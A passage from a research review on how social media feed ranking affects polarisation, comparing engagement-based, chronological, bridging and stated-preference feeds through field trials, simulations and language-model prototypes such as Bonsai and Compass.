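Kim and colleagues asked people about their ideal feed, avoiding labels such as "divisive content" to try to limit self-flattering answers. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react by instinct. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they would want in their ideal feed. The posts included mainstream news, fact-checks, science, conspiracy theories and posts from fiercely partisan pages. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't react to such posts any more often.

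Some of that gap comes from the study's design. People had to react quickly but could take their time allocating coins, and they were answering different questions in the two tasks. The researchers also excluded anyone without a gap, which they defined as reacting to a kind of low-quality post and later giving that kind one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin is only a weak sign of rejection. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this loose definition.

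When asked why they reacted to posts they valued little, participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms make money from it and that the most active users have too much influence on what everyone sees. D'Ignazi's experiment supports the last explanation, since people at the political extremes were more willing to like and share. But these explanations concern what an algorithm does with reactions. The researchers had picked the eight posts themselves, so no ranking algorithm caused the participants' reactions.

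In a later interview, each participant arranged posts from a set of 15 for an invented reader. Their orderings were even less similar to a feed sorted by total engagement than random orderings were. They leaned left, as the participants did, but mixed sources from both political sides about as much as the engagement feed did. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers. This evidence is thin, because the researchers had deliberately included both sides in the set.

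Four of the 20 participants produced something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but could not tell which sources were reliable. A platform that asked these two to choose posts would have learned little about their wish for accuracy.

### Why race and religion differ from politics

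Agan and colleagues found that Facebook users' ratings showed no preference for friends of their own race and very little for friends of their own religion. Ranking by those ratings should therefore remove the favouritism that News Feed added, although the researchers did not build such a feed. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated wishes on Twitter gave people more political content from their own side.

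One explanation is that political favouritism is partly deliberate. In the model of snap choices, ranking by stated preference removes the automatic bias, b, but doesn't change the value of the post, u. If people still value their own party's posts more after thinking about it, the favouritism is part of u and a stated-preference feed will keep it. Other choices that take some thought suggest the same. People follow accounts that share their values, and hardly any readers who had a political slider in Chopra's news app used it to read the other side's version.

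Automatic reactions may also work differently in politics. A hurried user may pass over a friend of another race, but stop to argue with a post from the other party. This second reaction amounts to a negative b. The figures below are invented, and every post is worth the same to the user:

| Post | Value (u) | Automatic bias (b) | Chance of a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the user's own group | 1 | none | 73% |
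| From a friend of another race | 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| From the other political party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |

Ranking by stated wishes instead of reactions would place all three posts equally. The friend of another race would gain exposure and the other party would lose it, even though this user has no deliberate preference for either group.

The Twitter audit offers some support for this. Its engagement timeline showed left-leaning users more political tweets from the right, and in the later study on X, Democrats' replies went to posts that clashed with their values. Neither study found a similar pattern on the right. But angry replies can't be the full explanation, because people also favoured their own side in their survey answers.

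It is unclear whether they would have done so after more thought. Some of their answers about individual tweets may have been as automatic as a click. The film task separated automatic choices from considered ones by hurrying some people and giving others time, but none of these studies did the same with political posts. Kim's participants had the most time, but they were choosing for a stranger.

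Agan and colleagues propose a remedy in which a platform would survey a small sample of users to learn which kinds of post people click on more or less than they say they want to, then adjust everyone's ranking accordingly. The method needs no list of protected groups. Applied to race, it should bring back friends whom the feed had pushed down, but it could also remove political opponents whom people say they don't want to hear from.

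They also propose using the difference between quick and considered behaviour to correct for automatic bias. This assumes that considered behaviour is closer to what people want. They include commenting among their examples of less automatic behaviour, but on X, replies matched people's values less well than likes did. People can think carefully about a reply and still not want to see more posts like the one they replied to.

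The studies also define groups differently. The Facebook audits classified posts by who wrote them, and a friend's race has little bearing on whether a post is worth reading. The Twitter audit classified the political content of the tweet itself, which matters much more to whether someone wants to read it. Facebook users had also already accepted the people posting as friends. A closer political equivalent to the Facebook audits would be to ask users how much they want to see holiday photographs from friends who vote for the other party.

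## Field experiments that change feeds for weeks or months

The irritation that Milli and colleagues recorded just after people read a tweet may fade by the next morning. To learn whether a feed changes attitudes for longer, researchers have to alter what people see for days or months and survey them before and after. Four large trials did this between 2020 and 2025. They removed engagement-based ranking, switched it on, or reordered the posts it had chosen, but none replaced it with stated-preference ranking. The trials can show how much a feed changes opinion and which changes to the feed matter, but any conclusions about stated-preference ranking have to be inferred.

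*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) tested a screen within Facebook that prompted people to actively choose their news. The prompt made people's news on Facebook less partisan, and the effect persisted. It also brought that news closer to what they said they wanted. In the Twitter audit, by contrast, ranking by people's answers about single tweets produced a more one-sided timeline, so people may ask for more balance when they consider their news as a whole. But the prompt changed which news people selected, not how Facebook ranked posts.

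Bluesky would suit a full test because the social network lets outsiders build their own feeds. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed of academic papers, mentions a team that had piloted a control panel for Bluesky posts but had not yet connected it to a working feed.

### Facebook and Instagram in date order

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and left the other participants on the default algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

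*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the new feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw, and sources from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so people still saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every opposing one. Posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences filled the space.

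People also spent less time on the platforms. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, reports that time on Facebook fell by 21%, while he had predicted 8%. He suspects a feedback loop in which people with a duller feed log in and post less, so they receive fewer likes and comments and then log in even less. Some of their time went to TikTok and YouTube, which have their own ranking algorithms.

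Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed caused no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD, so a much larger effect is unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. Some effects may also have cancelled out, since people saw less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and saw less of everything because they used Facebook less. Eckles points to one small exception, a fall of 0.035 SD in news knowledge when the results were estimated without weighting them to represent all users.

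In a sister experiment, according to Iyer, researchers reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation. Models in which agreeable content steadily pulls opinion to one side would predict some change, though three months may be too short for it to appear.

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with the academics on these trials. Princeton SPIA reports that the company could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

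### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trial took an algorithm away from people who were already used to it, so it could not show what happens when people first start using one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing the algorithm, without the platform's help, in the trial of nearly 5,000 X users that Nature Asia reported.

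In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the trial, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people kept their usual feed and others had to switch.

Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime.

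Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who moved to the chronological feed ended up 0.017 SD more conservative on the same overall measure than those who kept the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small sample can't explain the lack of effect, because three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.045 SD, which rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

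Neither switch affected feelings towards the parties. A combined index of partisanship and affective polarisation changed by −0.004 SD when the algorithm was turned on and by 0.002 SD when it was turned off. So opinion on issues can shift without a change in hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues also saw signs that the shift came from Republicans and independents and that Democrats hardly moved, but they had too few participants to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the two parties' supporters moved further apart on these issues.

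### How a follow outlasts the algorithm

Switching an algorithm on had an effect, but switching it off did not. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people followed accounts the algorithm had shown them and kept following them afterwards.

The researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological one. It also had about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on then followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD), including more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD). People who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

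The influence can then reach a feed that has no algorithm:

1. The algorithm shows a user posts from an activist she has never heard of.
2. She likes them and follows the activist.
3. She returns to the chronological feed, where the activist's posts now appear because she asked for them.

Gauthier and colleagues could check the last step because the extension recorded people's chronological feeds even when they were using the algorithmic one. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people assigned to the algorithm than for people who stayed. This comparison includes few people, since only 599 ran the extension at the end and most participants had started on the algorithmic feed.

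People can follow only accounts they have come across, and here an engagement-based algorithm had helped determine which accounts people saw. A chronological feed is therefore a poor guide to what people would want if no algorithm had ever influenced them. The same may be true of a stated-preference feed whose designers treat follows as statements of what users want. This would also help explain the Meta trial's result, because people whose feeds were no longer ranked by the algorithm still followed the accounts it had led them to.

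The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control. The researchers also did not assign anyone to follow particular accounts, so they cannot prove that the follows changed people's opinions.

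The conservative direction of the shift is specific to Musk's X in 2023. An engagement-based algorithm on a platform with different users and a different owner might favour the left or neither side.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed one part of a feed rather than replacing the whole feed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, their 1,256 participants used X in a browser with an extension that reordered the For You feed as it loaded.

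A language model checked every political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw before the changes began. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes two parallel ten-day experiments, each with its own control group. The extension did not change the feed for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, and added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics in the other.

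Pushing the posts down reduced people's exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, participants rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-point thermometer than the control group did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Adding posts raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. The large cut and the modest increase had estimated effects of similar size, but the intervals are so wide that one true effect could be several times the other.

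Anger and sadness, as reported in questions within the feed, also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. A survey the day after the trial ended showed no significant difference in emotions. Because that survey came so soon, nobody knows how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted. Neither experiment significantly changed time spent on X or rates of liking and reposting. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they guessed the purpose and answered to please the researchers.

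The researchers decided what counted as hostile and did not ask participants whether they wanted less of it. The hostility penalty in the Twitter audit was similar in that respect. Following people's own wishes might not have the same effect, because the audit's stated-preference timeline kept almost as many attacks on readers' opponents as the engagement timeline. In Piccardi's trial, the posts that made people colder toward the other party were hostile ones from their own side. A feed that gave people the posts they asked for could therefore keep much of the content that turns them against the other party.

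### Ranking for approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans would value one post, while 30% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans would value another. If the two groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average, at 32% against 29%. A simple bridging formula could instead score each post by the percentage from the group less likely to value it, which would rank the second post higher, at 28% against 4%.

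Bridging is a rule for combining the preferences of different groups, and it does not depend on how the platform measures them. The platform could count likes from each side, which would make bridging a ranking by revealed preferences, or it could use survey answers from each side.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging in a trial with 9,386 people. Three of the five ranking methods came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, while a control group kept the platforms' own ranking. The five methods were:

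- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
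- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal figure taking a typically conservative view.
- **Add News** inserted stories on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

Only Diverse Approval estimated approval on each side. The two Uprank methods scored posts by their wording, on the assumption that constructive language helps people get along. None of the five methods used what participants said they wanted to see.

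Together, the five methods reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards their opponents and partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Only two methods, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News", had significant effects individually, of 0.042 and 0.044 SD. The estimates for the other three were in the same direction. Moving constructive posts up without moving toxic ones down had no significant effect, but the two Uprank methods did not differ significantly from each other, so it is too early to attribute the effect to downranking.

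The 0.027 SD result passed the usual 5% test, but it was one of ten main outcomes. If nothing had really changed and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten passed. The agreement among all five estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared every method with the same control group. If that group became a little more hostile by chance, all five methods would seem to work. Piccardi's result is better support because it comes from a separate trial.

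The altered feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes. They increased time on X by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking was evidently not the best possible one even for holding people's attention. Diverse Approval was the exception and reduced time on X.

Reported experience also got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Most of that drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which lowered it by 0.068 and 0.064 SD. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they note that these two methods added posts from accounts people did not follow and may have displaced posts people valued. The method that combined bridging with less toxicity did not significantly worsen people's experience. A feed can apparently reduce polarisation and still be one people like, though Add News reduced polarisation while making people's experience worse.

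### Effect sizes side by side

| Trial and change | Length of change | Affective polarisation | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm off | 3 months | No detectable change | Facebook time −21% |
| X, algorithm on | 7 weeks | −0.004 SD (index includes partisanship) | Engagement +0.14 SD |
| X, algorithm off | 7 weeks | +0.002 SD (same index) | Engagement −0.06 SD, not significant |
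| X, hostile posts moved down | 7 days | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer | No significant change |
| X, hostile posts added | 7 days | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder | No significant change |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, five methods together | 6 months | −0.027 SD; gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day |

The trials that chose posts for their content changed how supporters of each party felt about the other, while those that switched the whole feed between algorithmic and date order had no detectable effect on these feelings. The two results don't contradict each other, because an effect of 0.027 SD is slightly too small for the Meta trial to have detected reliably.

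The trials also removed different amounts of hostile content. Piccardi's team required participants to have feeds with at least 5% political posts and asked them to use X only in a browser, so the extension covered nearly all their use if they complied. Stray's team could not alter phone apps, where most people use social media, so their participants presumably still saw the ordinary feeds there. That could explain why changing feeds for six months had no larger effect than changing them for one week.

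All of these effects are small. Stray and colleagues compare their effect of 1.5 degrees with the rise in American affective polarisation, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. Their effect is therefore equal to about two and a half years of that rise, though the comparison doesn't mean that feeds caused it.

A newer trial looked at how hostile people believe others to be. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady in which 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three custom Bluesky feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement-based feed came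 to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared.

The third feed reduced the reach of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. Like Stray's methods, the third feed's design followed the researchers' view of what makes a good feed.

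### If everyone's feed changed at once

In the four main trials, a small share of users got a new feed while almost everyone they knew kept the old one. Facebook had at least 208 million adult users in the United States at the time of the Meta trial, so the trial's 23,000 Facebook participants were about one in 9,000 of them. According to Iyer's summary, Guess and colleagues warned that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic.

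Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) explain in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that a randomised trial gives an unbiased answer only if one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. People on a social network constantly react to each other, so the control group can pick up some of the treatment. With one user in 9,000 taking part, this effect is probably tiny, but such a trial does not measure the effect of changing everybody's feed.

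Suppose a new ranking makes each feed 10% less hostile, and people who see calmer posts then share material that is 10% less hostile. A small trial would record a fall of 10%, because participants' friends would keep sharing what they always had. If the whole platform switched, the posts available for ranking would also be calmer, and hostility would fall by 19% (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect for this reason, and because creators might adapt what they produce, but their trial could not test either prediction. A platform-wide change could also have effects that counteract the fall, for instance if the friendliest users found the new feed dull and left.

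Outside researchers can use simulations to study changes they cannot impose on a platform. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One set of equations estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, so changing it simulates a new feed. Another set estimates which of those posts the user retweets, so changing it simulates a change in people's behaviour. They fitted the model to real retweets month by month, then simulated a chronological feed for every user.

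Segregation, meaning the division of politicians and outlets into clusters with little overlap in audience, fell in every month. Users also spread their attention over more accounts and retweeted somewhat less. Pisani and colleagues compared the intervention with training people to spot manipulation and with prompting them to think about accuracy, both of which left segregation essentially unchanged. A trial like Guess's could not have detected this fall, because it measured individuals and not how much the audiences of politicians and outlets overlapped.

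The model's monthly segregation figures correlated with the real ones at 0.61 and were usually too high. The model includes no attitudes, so less segregated audiences might dislike each other just as much. It also takes the leaders' posts as given. Its users never retweet anyone they did not retweet the month before, which rules out the process Gauthier and colleagues described, in which a feed shows people new accounts that they then follow.

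## Prototype feeds built from what users say

None of the field trials ranked a feed by what its own users had asked for. Until recently this was hard, because a platform could match keywords or topics but could not act on a sentence such as "show me research posts, but leave out the politics". Language models can follow such requests, and researchers have used them to build feeds from sliders, interviews and written requests. Five teams have tested these prototypes on groups of 15 to 400 people, measuring whether people recognised, liked or used the feeds they had asked for. None measured how much opposing political content people saw, how hostile it was, or whether anyone's opinions changed, so the evidence on politics comes mainly from what people asked for.

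### From a wish to a ranking

Most of the prototypes follow the same steps:

1. **Elicit.** The user moves sliders, writes a request or answers questions.
2. **Label.** A language model scores each candidate post against each part of the wish.
3. **Combine.** The system multiplies each score by the weight the user gave that part, and adds up the results.
4. **Sort.** Posts with the highest totals go to the top.
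5. **Correct.** The user looks at the feed and changes the wish.

The arithmetic is the same as in X's engagement formula, but the scores describe the post instead of the user's likely reaction to it, and the user rather than the company sets the weights.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system of this kind for X, using the 19 values from Schwartz's theory that Epstein's team used in its audit. Users set a slider for each value from −1 (show less) to +1 (show more). The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly a post's text, images and links express each value, from 0 to 6. The system ranks posts by their totals and keeps posts with equal totals in the order X gave them.

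Suppose a user sets caring to +1, achievement to +0.5 and societal security to −0.5, and leaves the other sliders at zero. The posts and ratings below are invented:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Societal security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours raise money after a fire | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| A colleague announces a promotion | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| An insult aimed at a senator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
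| An argument for tighter border controls | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The insult ranks above the argument about borders because none of the labels measures hostility. Posts that ignore a value and posts that contradict it also both get a rating of 0, so raising the slider for tolerance would not push an intolerant post below an unrelated one, such as a photo of a meal.

### Could people recognise their own feed?

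Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels on 4,562 posts that at least four people had already rated. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model was about as accurate as one human rater, but people disagree a good deal about which values a post expresses.

In the first experiment, 141 American X users saw two versions of their own feed side by side. One kept X's order, and the other began with posts that expressed a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They correctly identified the reordered feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

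In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, and others up to five or all 19. They then tried to recognise their settings in new batches of posts. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more. If everyone who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, people truly recognised their feed about 45% of the time with one slider and 23% with more. Moving still more sliders did not significantly reduce accuracy further. The comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and the test for a steady decline across all numbers of sliders was not significant.

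People recognized some values in a feed much more often than others. In the first experiment, they identified feeds ranked by "preservation of nature" 90% of the time, but feeds ranked by "respect" only 47% of the time, the lowest rate for any value. "Respect" is the value closest to civility, and the sliders define it as avoiding upsetting or harming other people. Only 17 people saw a feed ranked by it, so the 47% figure is very uncertain, but it gives no reason to think a "respect" slider would make a feed noticeably more civil.

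The researchers also compared the order of posts in the two feeds for the 47 people who could move every slider. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of all pairs of posts that both feeds put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the invented example, suppose X had shown the insult first, then the border argument, the fundraiser and the promotion. Of the six possible pairs, two keep their order and four are reversed, so tau is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33.

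The average tau in the experiment was 0.06, which means that, ignoring ties, the two feeds ordered about 53% of pairs the same way. The sliders therefore changed the order a great deal. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see, but the low tau alone can't establish that, because a random shuffle would also give a tau near zero. The sliders could only reorder posts X had already selected for that user, so someone hoping for calmer political opponents could see only those X had included.

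People's settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), so a platform that built a feed directly from a values questionnaire would often get the user's wishes wrong. In the experiments, participants judged which feed matched their settings, but not which one they would rather read.

### An interview before the feed

Sliders let users express only the wishes that designers thought of. Written requests allow much more, but people tend to leave things out. One participant in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked for live sports updates and got mostly the wrong kind of football, because he hadn't said he meant American leagues. Popowski and colleagues call this the "articulation gap" and tried to close it with an interview.

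Users answer a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then the qualities a post should have. They mark each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model turns the conversation into a description of which posts should score near 1 and which should score 0. The system then removes posts on irrelevant topics before scoring the rest. When the researchers combined filtering and scoring in one step, posts on excluded topics could still score highly for their other qualities.

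In the main experiment, 400 people each described a feed in their own words. Half then went through the interview, while the others wrote a second description using a short list of things to consider. Everyone compared the two resulting feeds of Bluesky posts. An earlier version of the experiment had 102 participants.

| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
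|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, main study | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Rewriting, main study | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| Interview, earlier study | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Rewriting, earlier study | 31% | 44% | 25% |

In the earlier study, the interview led by 40% to 38%, a difference of about one person. The main study gives better evidence that the interview helped, though nearly three in ten people still preferred the feed built from their own unaided description.

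People reacted more strongly to the interview than to rewriting their own descriptions, both positively and negatively, partly because the interview changed the feed more. People who rewrote their descriptions often altered little, and some couldn't tell the two feeds apart. The interview could add a missing requirement, such as which region "my community" meant, but it could also obscure the one thing a person cared about. Someone who had asked for positive posts got a long description centred on fashion, and preferred the first feed because it was more positive.

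The system also ran out of suitable posts for very detailed requests, since it searched no more than 20,000. In the earlier study, eight people complained of irrelevant posts in their interview feed. In four of those cases, the system had scored the posts markedly lower than those in the first feed. The researchers then added the importance ratings and told the interviewer to avoid excessive detail. These changes may partly explain the better result in the main study, but the participants and the rating scale were also different.

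The interview also seems to have changed what people wanted. Interviewed users gave lower ratings to the posts selected using their first descriptions than the other group gave to theirs. Many adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them. In one case, a request for "unbiased news" grew into a description that marked down partisan posts, "culture-war framing" and appeals to contact elected representatives. The user may have agreed with all of this, but whoever writes the interviewer's instructions has some influence over which political posts people say they don't want.

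### Written requests and reminders during use

These experiments each took a single session, but *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) had 15 Bluesky users use their feeds for a median of 11 days. The user writes a request, and a language model proposes accounts, searches and existing feeds to draw from, along with lists of what to include and limit. The user edits these proposals before another model call scores each post from 0 to 10. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count. Popularity is based on other people's likes, reposts and replies, so a feed built from a stated wish can still rank posts higher because they provoke a reaction.

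Participants built 36 feeds. Several said they had found posts they would otherwise have missed. One liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would show more like it, so they didn't face the problem that Shirali's strategic listener has to solve. The study had no comparison group, and all but one of the participants were academics, so it is better evidence of how people use such a tool than of how well it works for the public.

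Compass, a browser extension by Barua and colleagues, lets people watching YouTube Shorts name things they want to see more of or avoid. When it is unclear whether a video matches, Compass prompts the user immediately. It also suggests preferences based on behaviour, for example after someone dislikes a video.

Compass acts on a user's request by simulating viewing behaviour. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user asked for, the extension searches for suitable videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm infers an interest. If that fails, it inserts videos directly. It also removes videos the user wants to avoid.

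Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people for ten days. Another seven used a version with a separate settings page, where they had to restart the steering themselves after the initial round. Compass users refined their wishes an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. One person in that group forgot that the system existed. Requested videos made up 49.3% of what Compass users watched, compared with 20.3% for the other group. The difference in unwanted videos could have been due to chance.

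The extra wanted videos came largely from automatic steering, which ran about 21 times per person with Compass and six times without it. The experiment can't show how much the questions added. Compass users spent 58.7% of their viewing time on the wanted videos, more than those videos' share of the feed. People watched what they had asked for when the feed supplied it, although the questions that appeared during those videos may have kept them watching a little longer.

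### Wishes that are hard to put into words

Even with help, people struggled to describe some of their preferences. One Bonsai user could not define his sense of humour for the system. Another wanted to exclude a kind of promotional post but could not say what set it apart. Pointing at examples may be easier. In Compass, users made 76 of the 92 refinements by marking a video as a good or bad match.

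Some people could easily describe what they wanted but felt uncomfortable writing it down. One person wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when others had to live through it. Another thought ordinary feeds created an echo chamber anyway, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Written requests may therefore understate how much people want to avoid politics or opposing views, though their behaviour would still show it.

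What users want also changes with their circumstances. Compass users asked for New York restaurants or the Champions League because of something happening in their lives, and a feed that kept following such requests would soon be out of date. Asking users again while they use the app helps, but it interrupts people who opened it to relax. One Bonsai user wanted more control and also "to continue to be lazy".

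Labelling errors add to the difficulty. When seven people checked posts from 14 Bonsai feeds, they judged 70% relevant, 16% not relevant, and 7% to be posts the system should have excluded. For Compass, participants labelled 408 pairs of wishes and videos. Against these labels, the researchers' method for comparing the two groups' feeds would score a relevant video above an irrelevant one about 84% of the time, so the figures for wanted content are approximate.

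Accurate labelling is also expensive. Bonsai uses a large language model to score every post, which its designers consider impractical for a big platform. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model only in training, to simulate whether users would approve of an item given their request. Smaller models learn to approximate those judgements, and their predictions become a term in a conventional ranking formula. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a social network for film reviews, people reported more control and satisfaction, and engagement did not fall. Films are a much easier test than political argument.

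### Few people build a feed

Anyone on Bluesky can build a feed. In *Bluesky*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) counted 39,639 custom feeds built by 18,352 people, about 0.4% of the network's 5 million users at the time. Only 2.8% of users had publicly liked a feed, though others may have used one without liking it. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* that Bluesky had over 45 million users and more than 100,000 feeds by September 2026. The number of users had grown about ninefold and the number of feeds about two and a half times.

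Most of these feeds match keywords. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who make them and found that they were unpaid hobbyists with little data on how others use their feeds. Someone who subscribes to a hobbyist's science feed states only a broad preference, much like following an account, and the hobbyist decides what counts as science.

Bluesky is testing an AI tool that should make building a feed easier, but ease of use may not be enough. In the Bonsai study, a researcher guided 15 volunteers through the process, yet six of them found their first feed inadequate and either gave up on it or built another.

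### What a faithful feed leaves out

In 15 of the 36 Bonsai feeds, users asked the system to remove or reduce something, and politics came up repeatedly. One person wanted colleagues' research posts without their political ones, and was very happy with the result. Another asked for trustworthy, neutral sources, said a little liberal bias was acceptable, and ruled out conservative outlets. In Compass, seven of the nine wishes the researchers grouped under "Politics & Conflict" were requests to avoid something, although the group also included wishes about guns and what appears to be a video game.

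These requests would affect public opinion in different ways. A feed without politics removes reasoned arguments along with insults, and may leave its user less informed. A feed without conservative outlets keeps political content but removes one side, as ranking by stated preferences tended to do in the Twitter audit. People can also ask for opposing views, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of a user who wants "respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". Nobody has measured how many people would make such a request, or whether they would keep it after using the feed for a week.

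The prototypes handle requests for balance poorly, and this is the kind of wish that limits one-sided drift in Rossi's model. Popowski's system scored each post separately, so it could not have carried out such a request. The researchers had also told the interviewer not to ask about the mix of posts. Jahanbakhsh's sliders also score one post at a time. Compass tracks how often posts matching each wish appear in the feed, but only to keep each wish above a minimum, and one participant who expected an even split between wishes didn't get one.

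Popowski and colleagues hope that people will build several feeds for different purposes, with the system suggesting some informative ones. Users could ignore these suggestions. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consider limiting how far anyone can raise or lower a value in their feed compared with the rest of the population. If the minimum for "tradition" were the level that the lowest tenth of users see, someone who asked for none would still see that much. Such a limit would protect some variety by overriding what users ask for, and someone other than the user would have to set it.

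## Surveys and user controls on large platforms

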